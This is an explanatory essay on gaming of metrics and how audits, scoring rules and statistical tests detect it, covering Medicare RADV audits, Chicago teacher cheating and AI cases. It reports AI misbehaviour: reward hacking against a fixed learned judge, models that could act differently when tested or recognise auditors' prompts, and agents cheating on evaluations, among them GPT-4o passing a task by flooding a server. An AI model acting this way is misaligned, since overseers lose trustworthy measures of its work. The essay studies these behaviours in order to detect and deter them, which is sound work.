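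A small supply of true results can also make an automatic judge more reliable. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) trained a language model to write programs, using a learned judge's scores as the reward. They could check whether a program worked by running it. When the judge stayed fixed, its scores rose while the true reward fell by 90%. When they kept retraining the judge on a 10% stream of true results, the true reward ended six times as high as with the fixed judge. Retraining it on the same number of another AI model's judgments worked less well, so the benefit came from the true results and not just from the retraining.

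In a simpler experiment, Reddy and Karmakar found that results for the programs the judge ranked highly were about ten times as useful for retraining it as results for randomly chosen programs. Selection pushes a judge's errors to the top of its ranking, so checking the top programs improves it most. But like the Medicare audits of suspect codes, these checks do not show how common errors are overall.

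### Paying sellers by a scoring rule

A user can also tie the price itself to the outcome. In *LLM eBay*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) design a marketplace for language models that people have adapted to particular writing styles. A model close to the buyer's own style needs less further training to match it. Sellers know their models' styles but buyers don't, so a seller can claim whichever style is most in demand.

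The seller describes the style as a list of numbers. The platform runs the model on hidden prompts, measures the style of its answers in the same way, and pays for each sale

price + λ × price × max(2⟨claim, measurement⟩ − |claim|², −δ)

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and |claim|² is the sum of the claim's squared numbers. λ sets how much accuracy counts, and δ limits the loss from one unlucky measurement. If the measurement is right on average, the expected score before applying δ equals |truth|² − |claim − truth|². This score falls with the square of the error and is highest when the claim is true. Economists call a rule with this last property a *proper scoring rule*.

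Suppose a model's true style is (0.8, 0.6), the price is $50, λ is 0.6 and each sale costs the seller $10. An honest seller makes ten sales.

| Claim | Score | Payment per sale | Profit per sale | Sales needed to beat honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), true | 1.00 | $80.00 | $70.00 | |
| (0.6, 0.8), shaded | 0.92 | $77.60 | $67.60 | 11 |
| (0, 1), false | 0.20 | $56.00 | $46.00 | 16 |

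The false claim has to attract six more buyers to be worthwhile, but the shaded one needs only one, because squaring the error makes the penalty for small exaggerations very small. Shen and colleagues state that honesty is the best policy only if no other claim would bring in more profit from extra buyers than it loses in score. To reduce the temptation to exaggerate, the platform shows buyers the average of the claim and its own measurement.

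In simulations where 40% of sellers were willing to misreport, the average error in sellers' claims was 0.424 when buyers saw only the claims, 0.147 when the platform measured styles but paid a flat price, and 0.015 with the scoring rule. Measurement alone therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. In a test with real models, buyers needed 8.5% fewer training steps (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 15.9%) than when they relied on the sellers' claims. This benefit is real but modest, and it will justify the design only if the hidden tests are cheap to run.

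The guarantee also assumes that sellers do not tailor their models to the test. A seller who guessed what the hidden prompts were like could train a model to use the popular style on such prompts and another style elsewhere. The model would score high because, like Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory, it would behave differently when tested.

### Does a fast proxy predict a slow outcome?

In an A/B test, a website compares two versions of a page by showing each to a random group of users. The company wants to know which version keeps more customers for a year, but it also wants to decide within days, so it uses a proxy such as clicks or minutes watched. If it knows the long-term results of old tests, it can check how well decisions based on the proxy would have turned out.

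Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, combines three checks into one score:

R = 0.6·C + 0.2·D + 0.2·(1 − F)

C is the correlation between a change's effect on the proxy and its effect on the long-term outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of tests in which both effects are in the same direction. F is the *fragility rate*, the share of user groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome for all users. In data from an advertising trial, the best proxy had C = 0.71, D = 1.00 and F = 0.13, so R = 0.80. In data from a video service, F was 0.68 and R was 0.62.

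The third check, which is the new one, compares each group's proxy with the outcome for all users. Amudala gives the example of longer watch time, which may mean that new users will stay but that heavy users are tiring of the service. An average over all users would hide this difference. The check can miss it too, because it doesn't use each group's own outcome.

| Watch time among heavy users | Heavy users who stay | All users who stay | PROXIMA flags heavy users | Proxy misleads about heavy users |
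|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | fewer | more | no | yes |
| falls | fewer | more | yes | no |

Amudala defends the choice by arguing that a company makes one decision for everyone and wants to know whether a group's proxy supports it. Comparing each group's proxy with that group's own outcome would be better for finding groups in which the proxy misleads. The groups also need to be large, because a group with no real effect will show the wrong sign about half the time.

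In Amudala's headline result, decisions based on the best proxies agreed with the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time, but a company that ignored the proxy and launched every change would have agreed exactly as often. Amudala built the 80 tests by dividing up existing data, and the long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests.

A Netflix study that Amudala cites used 200 real A/B tests. Predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with the 63-day results 95% of the time, and 79% of the changes the predictions favoured launching were worth launching. That is accurate enough to be useful for deciding seven weeks earlier. But checks like these use records from before anyone had a reason to game the proxy. Once teams earn bonuses for watch time, a company has to keep running some tests to the end, or it will not notice when the proxy stops predicting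 the long-term result.

### Delay, luck and disputed causes

Many outcomes take much longer than seven weeks. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) scored start-ups from 2012 to 2014, whose success took years to show. Delay weakens any penalty, since a manager who inflates this year's figures may have left before the results arrive. A user can hold back part of the payment until then, but honest parties also have to wait for their money.

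Testing a score on old cases avoids the wait for outcomes, but an AI judge may have learned those outcomes in training. Manchuliantsau froze the scores before combining them with the outcomes, which prevents later adjustment, but the outcomes were already public. An AI judge that saw the companies' names ranked a success above a failure 76% of the time, compared with 68% for a judge that did not see them. The difference could be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if the judge recognised some of the companies.

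Luck is a larger obstacle when cases are few. Manchuliantsau's own scoring method ranked successes above failures 76% of the time across 21 companies, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 47% to 98%, a range that includes the 50% expected from chance. The same problem affects anyone whose pay depends on results. If an honest adviser's recommendations succeed 70% of the time and a dishonest one's 60%, the success rate over 21 cases has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the difference between them. With 400 cases, the error falls to about 2 points. Anchoring therefore works much better for an insurer with thousands of members than for a teacher with one class.

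Even with plenty of data, the parties can disagree about what caused the result. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied pull requests at their company by between about 1.5 and 2.09. The range is so wide because much of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and He and colleagues cannot tell how much of that part was due to AI. If the company had agreed to pay its AI supplier for each extra pull request, the supplier could have claimed 23 per engineer per month and the company could have conceded only 10, both using the same records.

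The outcome is usually a proxy too. Whether a silent support customer orders again is better evidence than 72 hours of silence, but customers also leave over prices. Releases are closer to what users want than commits are, but a company can split one release into three. Once an anchor affects pay, people have a reason to game it, so the best anchors are hard to move without doing the real work, as SOFR is. The revert rate is easier to move. If the software company penalised reverts, an engineer who found a fault in a merged change could leave the change in place and submit a fix as a new pull request. The revert rate would fall and the number of pull requests would rise, even though users would have met the same fault.

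## Random audits and penalties

In a *random audit*, the user of a metric runs a costly but accurate check on a randomly chosen share of cases and penalises any gaming found. Everyone who games the metric risks a penalty, even though the user checks only a few cases. For example, if a lecturer has an assistant re-mark one in three of the essays that students grade, this affects how the students grade all of them, because they do not know which essays the assistant will pick.

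In the effort-and-gaming model, let *p* be the probability of an audit and *F* the penalty for each gamed point it finds, including any bonus that the measured party has to hand back. The party now chooses e and g to make

b(e + g) − pFg − e²/2 − kg²/2

as large as possible. One more gamed point brings in b but costs pF in expected penalties and kg in trouble, so

g = (b − pF)/k, and zero once pF reaches b

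Real effort stays at e = b. With a bonus of 10, k = 0.5 and one case in ten audited, gaming depends on the penalty as follows.

| Penalty per gamed point (F) | Points gamed (g) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 10, which only takes back the bonus | 18 |
| 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 |

Taking back the bonus hardly deters anyone, because a party caught one time in ten keeps, on average, nine tenths of its gains. With a penalty of F = 100, the teacher stops drilling question formats, and the school can safely pay the full bonus of 10 again. Its surplus rises from about 17 to 50 before the cost of auditing, so audits are worth up to about 33 per teacher. Because the school audits only a tenth of its teachers, it could spend up to about 330 on each audit.

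### Becker and Townsend

In his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only transfers it, so it looks cheapest to catch few people and fine them heavily. In the model, auditing 1% of cases with a penalty of F = 1,000 deters gaming as well as auditing 10% with F = 100, for a tenth of the cost.

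Very large penalties are a problem because auditors make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly classify 5% of honest points as gamed. A teacher who adds 10 honest points earns 100. With F = 100, she has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly losing 50, which she might accept. With F = 1,000, she has a one-in-a-hundred chance of wrongly losing 500, or five years' bonuses. The average loss is the same, but the larger penalty may well lead a cautious teacher to prefer a school that pays no bonus.

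In a 1979 paper on costly state verification, Robert Townsend examined which claims are worth checking. Suppose a borrower owes 100 and his business has made either 50 or 150, which the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. A borrower who reports 150 must repay in full, so the lender need not check him. A borrower who reports 50 may have made 150 and be lying to keep 100 instead of 50. If the lender takes everything from a borrower caught lying, inspecting a random half of the low claims is enough to deter lying, since a half chance of keeping 100 is worth no more than a certain 50. In Townsend's main result, the lender inspects every low claim, much as a bankruptcy court does, but he noted that random inspection could be cheaper.

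### What weakens the threat

Most penalties have a *cap*. Townsend's borrower, for example, can't lose more than he has. If the law limits F to 40, the school in the example has to audit 25% of cases instead of 10%. If the school can only take back the bonus, it has to audit every case. A long relationship can make up for a low cap, because the measured party also stands to lose its future income. Su (2026) derives this in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* for an AI agent that works for the same user over many tasks. The more the agent's future rewards depend on keeping its position, the less monitoring the user needs. The same should hold for an insurer that plans to stay in Medicare, but not for a manager about to retire.

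*Weak enforcement* lowers the expected penalty just as a small fine does. If the user collects only half of the penalties it announces, pF falls by half. The National Law Review reported that CMS was still completing its audits of 2018 payments and had not yet issued findings from them or demanded any money back. The law firm Proskauer describes a backlog of such audits that CMS is trying to clear. Delay alone makes a penalty cheaper, since at 5% interest a $100 debt due in eight years costs about $68 today. Successful audits can also undermine enforcement, because when they deter gaming they find very little, and their budget begins to look like waste.

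*Predictable samples* are worse. Suppose a teacher has ten classes and the school always audits the same one. The school still audits 10% of classes, but with F = 100 she games nothing in that class and 20 points in each of the other nine. To prevent this, the school should draw the sample after she submits her scores, using a method she can't predict or influence.

An auditor may also *depend on the party he audits*. If that party chooses and pays him, he may lose a client by being strict. If he overlooks half of the gaming he finds, the effective p in the example drops from 0.1 to 0.05, and gaming at F = 100 rises from zero to 10 points. UnitedHealth's external review of its home visits raises this concern, though nothing shows that the reviewers were lenient. The result would be easier to believe if CMS had assigned and paid the reviewers.

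Penalties deter gaming only if the measured party responds to them, which is a fair assumption about companies but less clearly true of AI models. In 240 runs with two language models, Su found that writing incentives into the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded at their tasks, but the experiment did not measure cheating. In the Dreadnode audit of cybersecurity puzzles, cheating fell when the instructions threatened automatic failure, but those instructions also listed the forbidden actions, so the threat may not have caused the drop.

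### How Medicare audits an insurer

CMS checks the diagnosis codes of private Medicare plans through a programme called Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV). Three Justice Department lawyers, Shumate, Raab and Shaw (2026), in *Brief for Appellants*, describe it in a lawsuit that Humana brought against the government. In outline, an audit runs like this:

1. CMS selects some of its contracts with insurers. It has historically picked about sixty for each payment year, according to the National Law Review.
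2. It draws a sample of the members covered by each contract. A method that CMS proposed in 2010 used 201 members, grouped by risk.
3. Reviewers look in the sampled members' medical records for evidence of each diagnosis that the insurer submitted for payment.
4. CMS works out how much it paid for the diagnoses without support.
5. It *extrapolates*, which means applying the sample's error rate to the whole contract.

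The fourth step can be illustrated with an example from Shumate and colleagues, an 80-year-old man whose 2023 risk score was 1.082, including 0.105 for diabetes. If his records contain no evidence of diabetes, his score should have been 0.977. At a hypothetical base rate of $1,000 a month, the insurer owes $1,260 for the year.

For the fifth step, suppose the average overpayment in a sample of 201 members is $300 and the contract covers 50,000 people. Overpayments in the sample total about $60,000, and extrapolating to the whole contract gives $15 million. The extrapolated total is uncertain because most members have no error and a few have large ones. If overpayments have a standard deviation of $1,500 per member, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about $5 million to $25 million. An auditor can allow for this uncertainty by claiming only the lower end. Halving the width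 of the interval would require a sample four times as large.

Under its final rule on these audits, CMS (2023) will use any statistically valid sampling method that suits the particular audit. This makes the sample harder for insurers to prepare for, but it also gives them more to dispute afterwards.

Extrapolation greatly increases the expected penalty. Suppose an insurer submits a false code worth $1,000, and CMS audits one contract in ten. If CMS recovers money only for sampled members, the code has a 1-in-10 chance of being in an audited contract and then a 1-in-250 chance of being in the sample, so the insurer can expect to repay 40 cents. If CMS extrapolates, the insurer can expect to repay $100 and keep $900. Audits that only recover overpayments have F = b, so they would have to cover every contract to remove the gain from false codes. The False Claims Act, which allows the government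 to claim triple damages, would lower the required share to a third, but only for claims that the government can prove were knowingly false.

### The litigation over extrapolation

For many years CMS recovered money only for the members in its samples, and the sums were small. When it proposed in 2010 to extrapolate from those samples, insurers objected that wrong codes in original Medicare's records made CMS's payment for each diagnosis too low, as in the earlier heart failure example.

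In 2012 CMS said it would introduce a *fee-for-service adjuster*, an offset that would let insurers keep part of the money for unsupported codes. It then commissioned a study, which concluded that errors in original Medicare's data had no systematic effect on payments. In 2018 it proposed to extrapolate without an adjuster. The 2023 final rule adopted this approach for payments from 2018 onward and dropped extrapolation for 2011 to 2017.

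CMS defended the decision by arguing that insurers were never entitled to payment for an unsupported diagnosis and should return all of it. It also argued that an audit is the wrong place to correct payment rates, and that an adjuster would be unfair because it would compensate only the plans that CMS happened to audit. In its fact sheet, CMS (2023) added that Congress had ordered it to cut private plans' risk scores by a minimum amount, and that it would be unreasonable to read the same law as requiring an offset in the insurers' favour. A federal appeals court had rejected a similar argument from UnitedHealthcare in 2021, in a case about a rule that gives insurers sixty days to refund a payment once they learn that the diagnosis lacks support. The court found no evidence that original Medicare's errors depressed payments to insurers.

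CMS's point about fairness is persuasive, because rates that are too low are too low for every plan and should be raised. But this does not show that the rates are right, and until that is settled, a plan no more careless than original Medicare may lose money in an audit. Insurers' studies contradicted CMS's, and the final rule did not rely on either side's figures. An adjuster would allow for honest mistakes, but a plan that invents diagnoses would get the same allowance.

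Humana sued over the missing adjuster, the rule's application to payments from as early as 2018, and a lack of proper notice. In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule solely on the notice claim, holding that CMS had justified the final rule with legal reasoning that insurers could not have foreseen from the proposal. The court left the dispute about payment rates undecided and did not question the statistics. Courts have long accepted sampling and extrapolation in original Medicare. The government appealed. Shumate and colleagues respond that CMS adopted what it had proposed, a rule with no adjuster, and that the law requires notice of a rule's provisions but not of every reason for them.

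### The November 2026 proposal

On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed changes to these audits as part of a larger anti-fraud package. It had earlier sought ideas for the package in a *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare*. CMS estimates the changes could bring in an average of about $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment on the proposal until 19 January 2027.

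At $9 billion a year, this estimate is far higher than the one CMS made when it issued the 2023 rule. CMS then expected to collect an additional $4.7 billion between 2023 and 2032, or less than half a billion a year, according to Milliman's *Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation RADV final rule*. The new estimate is also about a hundred times the combined annual overpayment to the two plans that the inspector general's office audited in September 2026, which Parduhn reported were overpaid by almost $180 million over two years. *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that CMS expects the whole package to save $90 billion over the next decade. Ten payment years at $9 billion would equal that total, so unless the two estimates are calculated differently, nearly all of the savings depend on these audits.

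CMS has estimated that it overpays private plans by more than $10 billion a year for unsupported diagnoses, about 7% of everything it pays them. If that figure is still roughly right, collecting $9 billion would mean recovering nearly all of the overpayments, which would require auditing almost every contract and losing few court cases. Insurers would also have to keep submitting unsupported codes. If audits deterred them, CMS would collect less each year and could fall short of the collections it estimated, but it would save money by overpaying less to begin with.

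Insurers are likely to repeat their objections about payment rates and the adjuster. Creighton, Harris and colleagues (2022) warned in *Overview and Implications of CMS's Proposed Changes to MA RADV*, an analysis published on an industry group's site, that the earlier version could substantially affect members as well as plans. Investors may have taken the new proposal seriously. EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026) reports that Humana's shares fell 13% and UnitedHealth's 10% two days after the announcement. However, the figures come from a promotional news release, and the falls may have had other causes.

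### Combining several imperfect checks

So far the audit has been accurate. Where no accurate check is affordable, several rough ones may do instead. Su considers a number of checks, of which check k catches a false claim with probability s_k. If the checks err independently and a caught claim does not pay, the share of false claims that can pay is at most

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_K)

which is the product of the miss rates. Three checks that each catch half of the false claims let through 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. Three checks that all fail on the same cases let through 50%, no better than one of them alone.

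The independence of the checks therefore matters more than their number. Three reviewers who read the same chart will all accept a diagnosis that a doctor invented and documented well. A chart, a hospital's admission records and a pharmacy's sales records come from different people, so they are less likely to all be wrong about the same claim. Checks that were independent in past data may not remain so, because someone who games the system will look for claims that pass all three, and false claims that every check misses will become more common.

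The product of the checks' miss rates does not limit the *gaming rate*, the share of claimed successes that are false, although Su presents it as a limit. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are false and three independent checks catch 70 of them. The remaining 10 get paid along with the 20 true claims, so a third of the paid claims are false, even though each false claim had only a 12.5% chance of getting through. How many false claims people make depends on what happens when they are caught. If a false claim earns $10 and being caught only means not getting paid, even a 12.5% chance is worth taking. A fine of $1.43 for each false claim caught would remove the expected gain. With a single check that catches half of false claims, the fine would have to be $10.

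In Su's simulation, a full set of incentives that included verification lowered the gaming rate from 33.3% to 11.5%. Su programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives, so the result tests the design's logic but provides little evidence about real agents.

The same formula helps to divide money among checks. The best buy is the check that reduces the logarithm of the miss rate most per dollar. With $6 to spend on each claim, a user could buy one check that catches 80% of false claims, or three $2 checks that catch 50% each. If the three $2 checks are independent, together they miss 12.5% of false claims, so they are better than the $6 check, which misses 20%. If they all fail on the same cases, they miss 50%, and the $6 check is much better.

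### Deciding whom to audit

A school with a limited audit budget also has to decide how to divide it among teachers. In the effort-and-gaming model, the two teachers have k values of 0.5 and 2, and each faces a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 50. Suppose the school's budget allows audit probabilities that add up to 20%. If each teacher has a 10% chance of being audited, they game 10 and 2.5 points, for a total of 12.5. If the school assigns the full 20% to the teacher with k = 0.5, who finds gaming easier, she stops completely and her colleague games 5 points, so the total falls to 5. Assigning the full 20% to the colleague instead would raise the total to 20.

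*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in federated learning, a method that lets organisations such as hospitals train a shared AI model without pooling their data. Each participant trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. The server cannot see the records, so it rewards participants according to their test scores. A participant can therefore send changes that do well on the tests but make the model worse in use. The server has the resources to audit only some participants in each round.

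Kim and colleagues measure how open a set of rules is to gaming as the largest gain in score a participant can get per unit of harm to the shared model. Their allocation method directs the audit budget to the participants with the most room for such gains. They prove that it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible allocation would. A guarantee of this size is common for *greedy* selection, which repeatedly picks the option that adds most to those already chosen.

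Suppose there are twelve cheating participants and the server can run two of three hidden tests. Test A would expose participants 1 to 6, test B would expose 7 to 12, and test C would expose 3 to 9. A greedy rule picks C first because it exposes seven, then adds B, which exposes three more. Running A and B would have exposed all twelve, so the greedy rule gets ten of twelve, or 83% of the best result. It does so without comparing every combination of tests, a comparison that becomes impractical when there are hundreds of possible tests.

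The guarantee is relative to the best use of the budget, so it is weak when the budget is small. A fixed rule is also predictable, so participants who can work out that they rank low on the list can expect not to be audited. It therefore makes sense to spend part of the budget on random audits, which also give the server a fair estimate of how common gaming is.

Kim and colleagues tested their framework in simplified simulations and in a federated experiment with a standard set of small clothing images. Some rules led to high scores but a poor shared model, and the researchers report that their methods could detect and reduce this problem without driving participants away. In their model, harsh penalties can make participants leave, and a few departures can set off more. Penalties above a certain strength also discourage harmless cooperation. The researchers assumed the participants' motives,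 so it is unknown how harsh penalties would have to be before real hospitals left.

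## Statistical tests that detect gaming

Existing data can often identify likely gamers, which helps a user with a small audit budget decide whom to audit. Someone who inflates one number rarely adjusts every other number that would change with it if the improvement were real. For example, a teacher who corrects her pupils' answer sheets raises their scores but not their knowledge, so the scores drop back the next year. Statistical tests detect such mismatches by comparing the data with what honest conduct would have produced. That baseline is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same teacher behaving honestly in the same year.

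### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

The economists Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They combined two signs of cheating, using every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave on a yearly multiple-choice test from 1993 to 2000.

One sign is a large gain that vanishes. They ranked each class from 0 to 1 by how much its pupils had gained since the previous year, ranked the same pupils' gains again a year later, and calculated

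swing = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.97 this year and 0.05 the next scores 1.84. Real learning mostly lasts, so a class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.97 and then 0.50, which would score 1.19.

The other sign is an odd pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt predicted each pupil's answers from past and future scores and background, and then ranked classes on four measures:

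- how unlikely the most unusual block of identical answers to consecutive questions was;
- how much the pupils' answers resembled one another over the whole test;
- whether that resemblance was concentrated in a few questions;
- whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right, compared with other pupils who had the same total.

Large swings in a class's test scores and odd patterns in its answers can each have an innocent cause. A class may have a lucky year, or a teacher may spend months on fractions, so that her pupils' answers on fractions all look alike. But in honest classes, the two signs should be nearly unrelated. Of 1,000 classes, 50 are in the top 5% for odd answers, and if the signs were unrelated, two or three of those 50 would also be in the top 5% for swings. If 13 are, about ten of them probably cheated, although the calculation doesn't show which ten.

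Jacob and Levitt estimated the expected overlap from classes in the middle of the range for odd answers, where they expected few cheats. This assumes that cheating makes both signs more likely, that cheating classes would otherwise have looked like the rest, and that in honest classes the weak link between the signs is the same at the extremes as in the middle. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because patterns often fail to hold at extremes. As a check, they applied the method to imaginary classes of randomly assigned pupils and found no cheating. But imaginary classes have no teacher, so the check could not rule out an unusual effect of real teaching. They also found that the questions with the most similar answers in suspect classes were no more likely to test a single skill than those in other classes, which is evidence against the fractions explanation.

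They estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one test, and in 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests pupils took each year, depending on the cut-offs. They summarise this as at least 4–5% of classes a year, which is a minimum because the method misses a lot of cheating. When they altered real answer sheets, changing three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it detected 4% of cases. With six answers changed for half the class, it detected just under 60%, or 34% if the changes were scattered instead of in a block. A class whose scores had improved little before the changes doesn't stand out even after them.

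The pattern of cheating also matched the incentives. After 1996, Chicago put schools with low reading scores on probation and made some pupils repeat a grade if they failed. Cheating rose in the weakest classes but not in average or strong ones. It was 65% less likely in classes that mixed two grades, where cheating would have required two sets of answers.

### Retesting the suspects

In spring 2002 the head of Chicago's schools let Jacob and Levitt choose classes for a retest (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Three to four weeks after the first exam, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and kept the answer sheets under guard. Jacob and Levitt had picked the suspect classes from the 2002 gains and answer patterns, because the 2003 scores did not exist yet. The table gives the reading results in points, where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

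| Classes | Gain from 2001 to 2002 | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Odd answers and large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Odd answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gains without odd answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading or maths) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The classes with odd answers and large gains lost more than a year's worth of progress within a month, and those with odd answers alone lost more than half a year's. If the falls came only from pupils trying less hard on a retest that did not count, the classes in the last two rows should have dropped about as much. The schools investigated the 29 classes with the largest falls and later began disciplinary action against a number of staff. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one such case in the preceding ten years.

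The results in maths were less clear. Scores in the most suspect classes fell by 10.7 points, but those classes still kept a gain of 19.3, more than the city average of 16.9. Without next year's scores, the method tends to flag classes with large gains, and some of those gains are real. False alarms therefore fall mostly on classes that improved, whose teachers a school may least want to accuse.

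In the retest, missing easy questions while getting hard ones right was also the best predictor of a fall in scores, and was associated with a fall of about 10 points in the most extreme 1% of classes. Identical blocks of answers were a much weaker predictor, although they look like strong evidence of cheating.

A teacher who drilled question formats would have passed this check. The retest was another version of the same exam, so her pupils would have kept their gains. She would have fallen in the group with large gains and ordinary answer patterns, which Jacob and Levitt label "good teachers".

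### Ranking parties by their willingness to game

Looking for unusual cases works only while gaming is unusual. If most insurers exaggerate their members' illnesses, an exaggerated figure looks normal. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, start instead from what each insurer gains and risks. An insurer whose members have a true diagnosis rate d* picks the reported rate d that makes

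R(d) − λ·c(d − d*)

as large as possible. R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures how strongly that cost deters this particular insurer, much as k did in the effort-and-gaming model. All insurers share the same R and c, so a lower λ means more willingness to game.

In one of the paper's examples, R(d) = d and c(x) = x². One more unit of reporting then brings in 1 and costs 2λ(d − d*), so the insurer stops at

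d = d* + 1/(2λ)

Insurer A has healthy members, with a true illness rate of 5%. Its λ is 10, so it reports 10%. Insurer B has sicker members, with a true rate of 12%. Its λ is 30, so it reports 13.7%. Although B reports more illness, A exaggerates by 5 percentage points, about three times B's 1.7.

An outsider sees only the reported rates and can't determine both the true rate and λ from them. A's 10% would fit a true rate of 5% with λ = 10, but also a true rate of 9% with λ = 50, or no illness with λ = 5. An outsider can work out only a minimum for λ, which is 5 for A and about 3.7 for B. Ranking the insurers by these minimums would put B first, and auditors would be sent to the wrong company.

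Comparing the two insurers on the same patients avoids the problem. If A insured B's members, it would report 17%, against B's 13.7%. The true rate is 12% in both cases, but the outsider doesn't need to know that, because the insurer with the lower λ reports more whatever the true rate is. Nobody can swap the members, but a statistical model can estimate what each insurer would have reported for patients of similar age, sex and medical history. Medical researchers compare two drugs in the same way when they have patient records but no trial.

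The comparison ranks the insurers by inflation but doesn't show how much each one inflates. If both added another three percentage points, the gap between them would stay the same. Geruso and Layton could estimate the level of inflation because they had original Medicare as a common benchmark.

Chang and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 20 parties, where they knew which five gamed the most. When the parties' populations differed a lot, auditing the seven parties ranked highest by their best method caught 86% of those five on average. An outlier search caught 52%, and picking seven at random would catch 35%. Ranking by payment alone could be worse than random, because it sends auditors to the parties with the sickest patients. When the populations were alike, the best method had no advantage over the outlier search.

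Claims data from private insurers are hard to get, so the Medicare case study ranks US states instead. Chang and colleagues took 37,893 people whose care original Medicare had paid for in 2018, and compared across states how often people with similar records were diagnosed with diabetes the next year. They then correlated the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which other researchers suspect of more upcoding. But the strongest correlation was only 0.29, and it was the only one of the five with a p-value below 0.05. Among 104 unrelated statistics, about five would have p-values that low by chance.

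This is weak evidence that the ranking detects gaming. The method assumes that any remaining difference between similar patients comes from gaming, but doctors in some states may find more diabetes because they test more people for it. The method also assumes that the patients' records are truthful. If an insurer invented diagnoses last year, its members would already look sick, and the diagnoses it invented this year would seem justified. Chang and colleagues warn that a ranking could be used to make unfounded accusations, and suggest running it alongside existing audits for a while without acting on the results.

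### Checking token counts one answer at a time

Token bills offer a firmer baseline, because an auditor with access to the model can find out how many tokens it would normally use for a given text. Artola Velasco and colleagues do this by making the model write the same text several times while blocking every token that would lead to different words. A weighted average of the resulting lengths gives the expected count. The evidence from answer number i is then

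E = tokens reported − tokens expected

One answer proves little, since a model sometimes splits a text in an unusual way by chance. The auditor therefore keeps a running score M, which starts at 1 and changes with each answer:

new M = old M × (1 + λE)

In this formula, λ is a small positive number that the auditor chooses. It is unrelated to the insurers' λ. The auditor flags the provider when M passes 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

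M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each answer that the provider is over-reporting. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair and his money stays at $1 on average. Suppose he stops if he reaches $20, which happens with probability p. His average is then at least 20p, because his money can't fall below zero. Since the average is $1, p is at most 1/20, however long the auditor keeps checking. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, an auditor who repeated the test after every answer and stopped at the first positive result would eventually flag almost any honest provider.

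A large λ builds up evidence quickly, but one unusually short report could push M below zero and break the guarantee. The researchers set λ using 400 honest answers, and for one Llama model it came to 0.07. If every answer from that model has three extra tokens, M grows by 21% each time and passes 20 after 16 answers. With one extra token per answer, it takes 45 answers. Random variation makes the actual number of answers less predictable.

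In simulations with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, dishonest providers split as many as three tokens in each answer. The test detected them after fewer than about 70 answers, and sooner when they overcharged more. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of each honest provider, though each audit covered at most 100 answers.

The auditor needs the model's probabilities for each token, so the test suits open models, or closed ones that a regulator can demand access to. A provider that recognised an auditor's questions could behave honestly only when answering those, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions during laboratory tests. The auditor can get around this by checking old bills that customers have saved.

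A provider that passes this kind of test has shown only that its token counts are right on average. If it added five tokens to half of its bills and removed five from the others, the average would still be correct, but customers with the inflated bills would overpay. A customer who disputes a single bill needs evidence about that bill, such as a signed count.

### Reading the records of AI tests

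When an AI agent attempts a test, software records its commands, their results and often its reasoning. This transcript can show that the agent passed by looking up the answer, but few people will read it because one task can produce 100 million tokens or more.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has language models read the transcripts first. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) describes a procedure that runs roughly like this:

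1. Start with "overzealous" reviewer models that apply a broad rule, such as flagging every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the intended one.
2. Have people check the flagged transcripts and store their verdicts.
3. Use the verdicts to narrow the rule, with examples of what counts as cheating and what doesn't.
4. Combine the scores of several reviewer models, and rewrite the rule where they disagree.

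It makes sense to flag too many cases at first, because a false alarm takes a person some time to read, whereas a missed case goes unnoticed. CAISI also found that reviewer models were much more reliable when they had the intended solution for comparison.

The tool found cases that could not be seen from the score alone. In one, CAISI had asked GPT-4o to disable a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. The model instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic scoring counted this as a pass. People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, but CAISI warns that the tool may have missed others.

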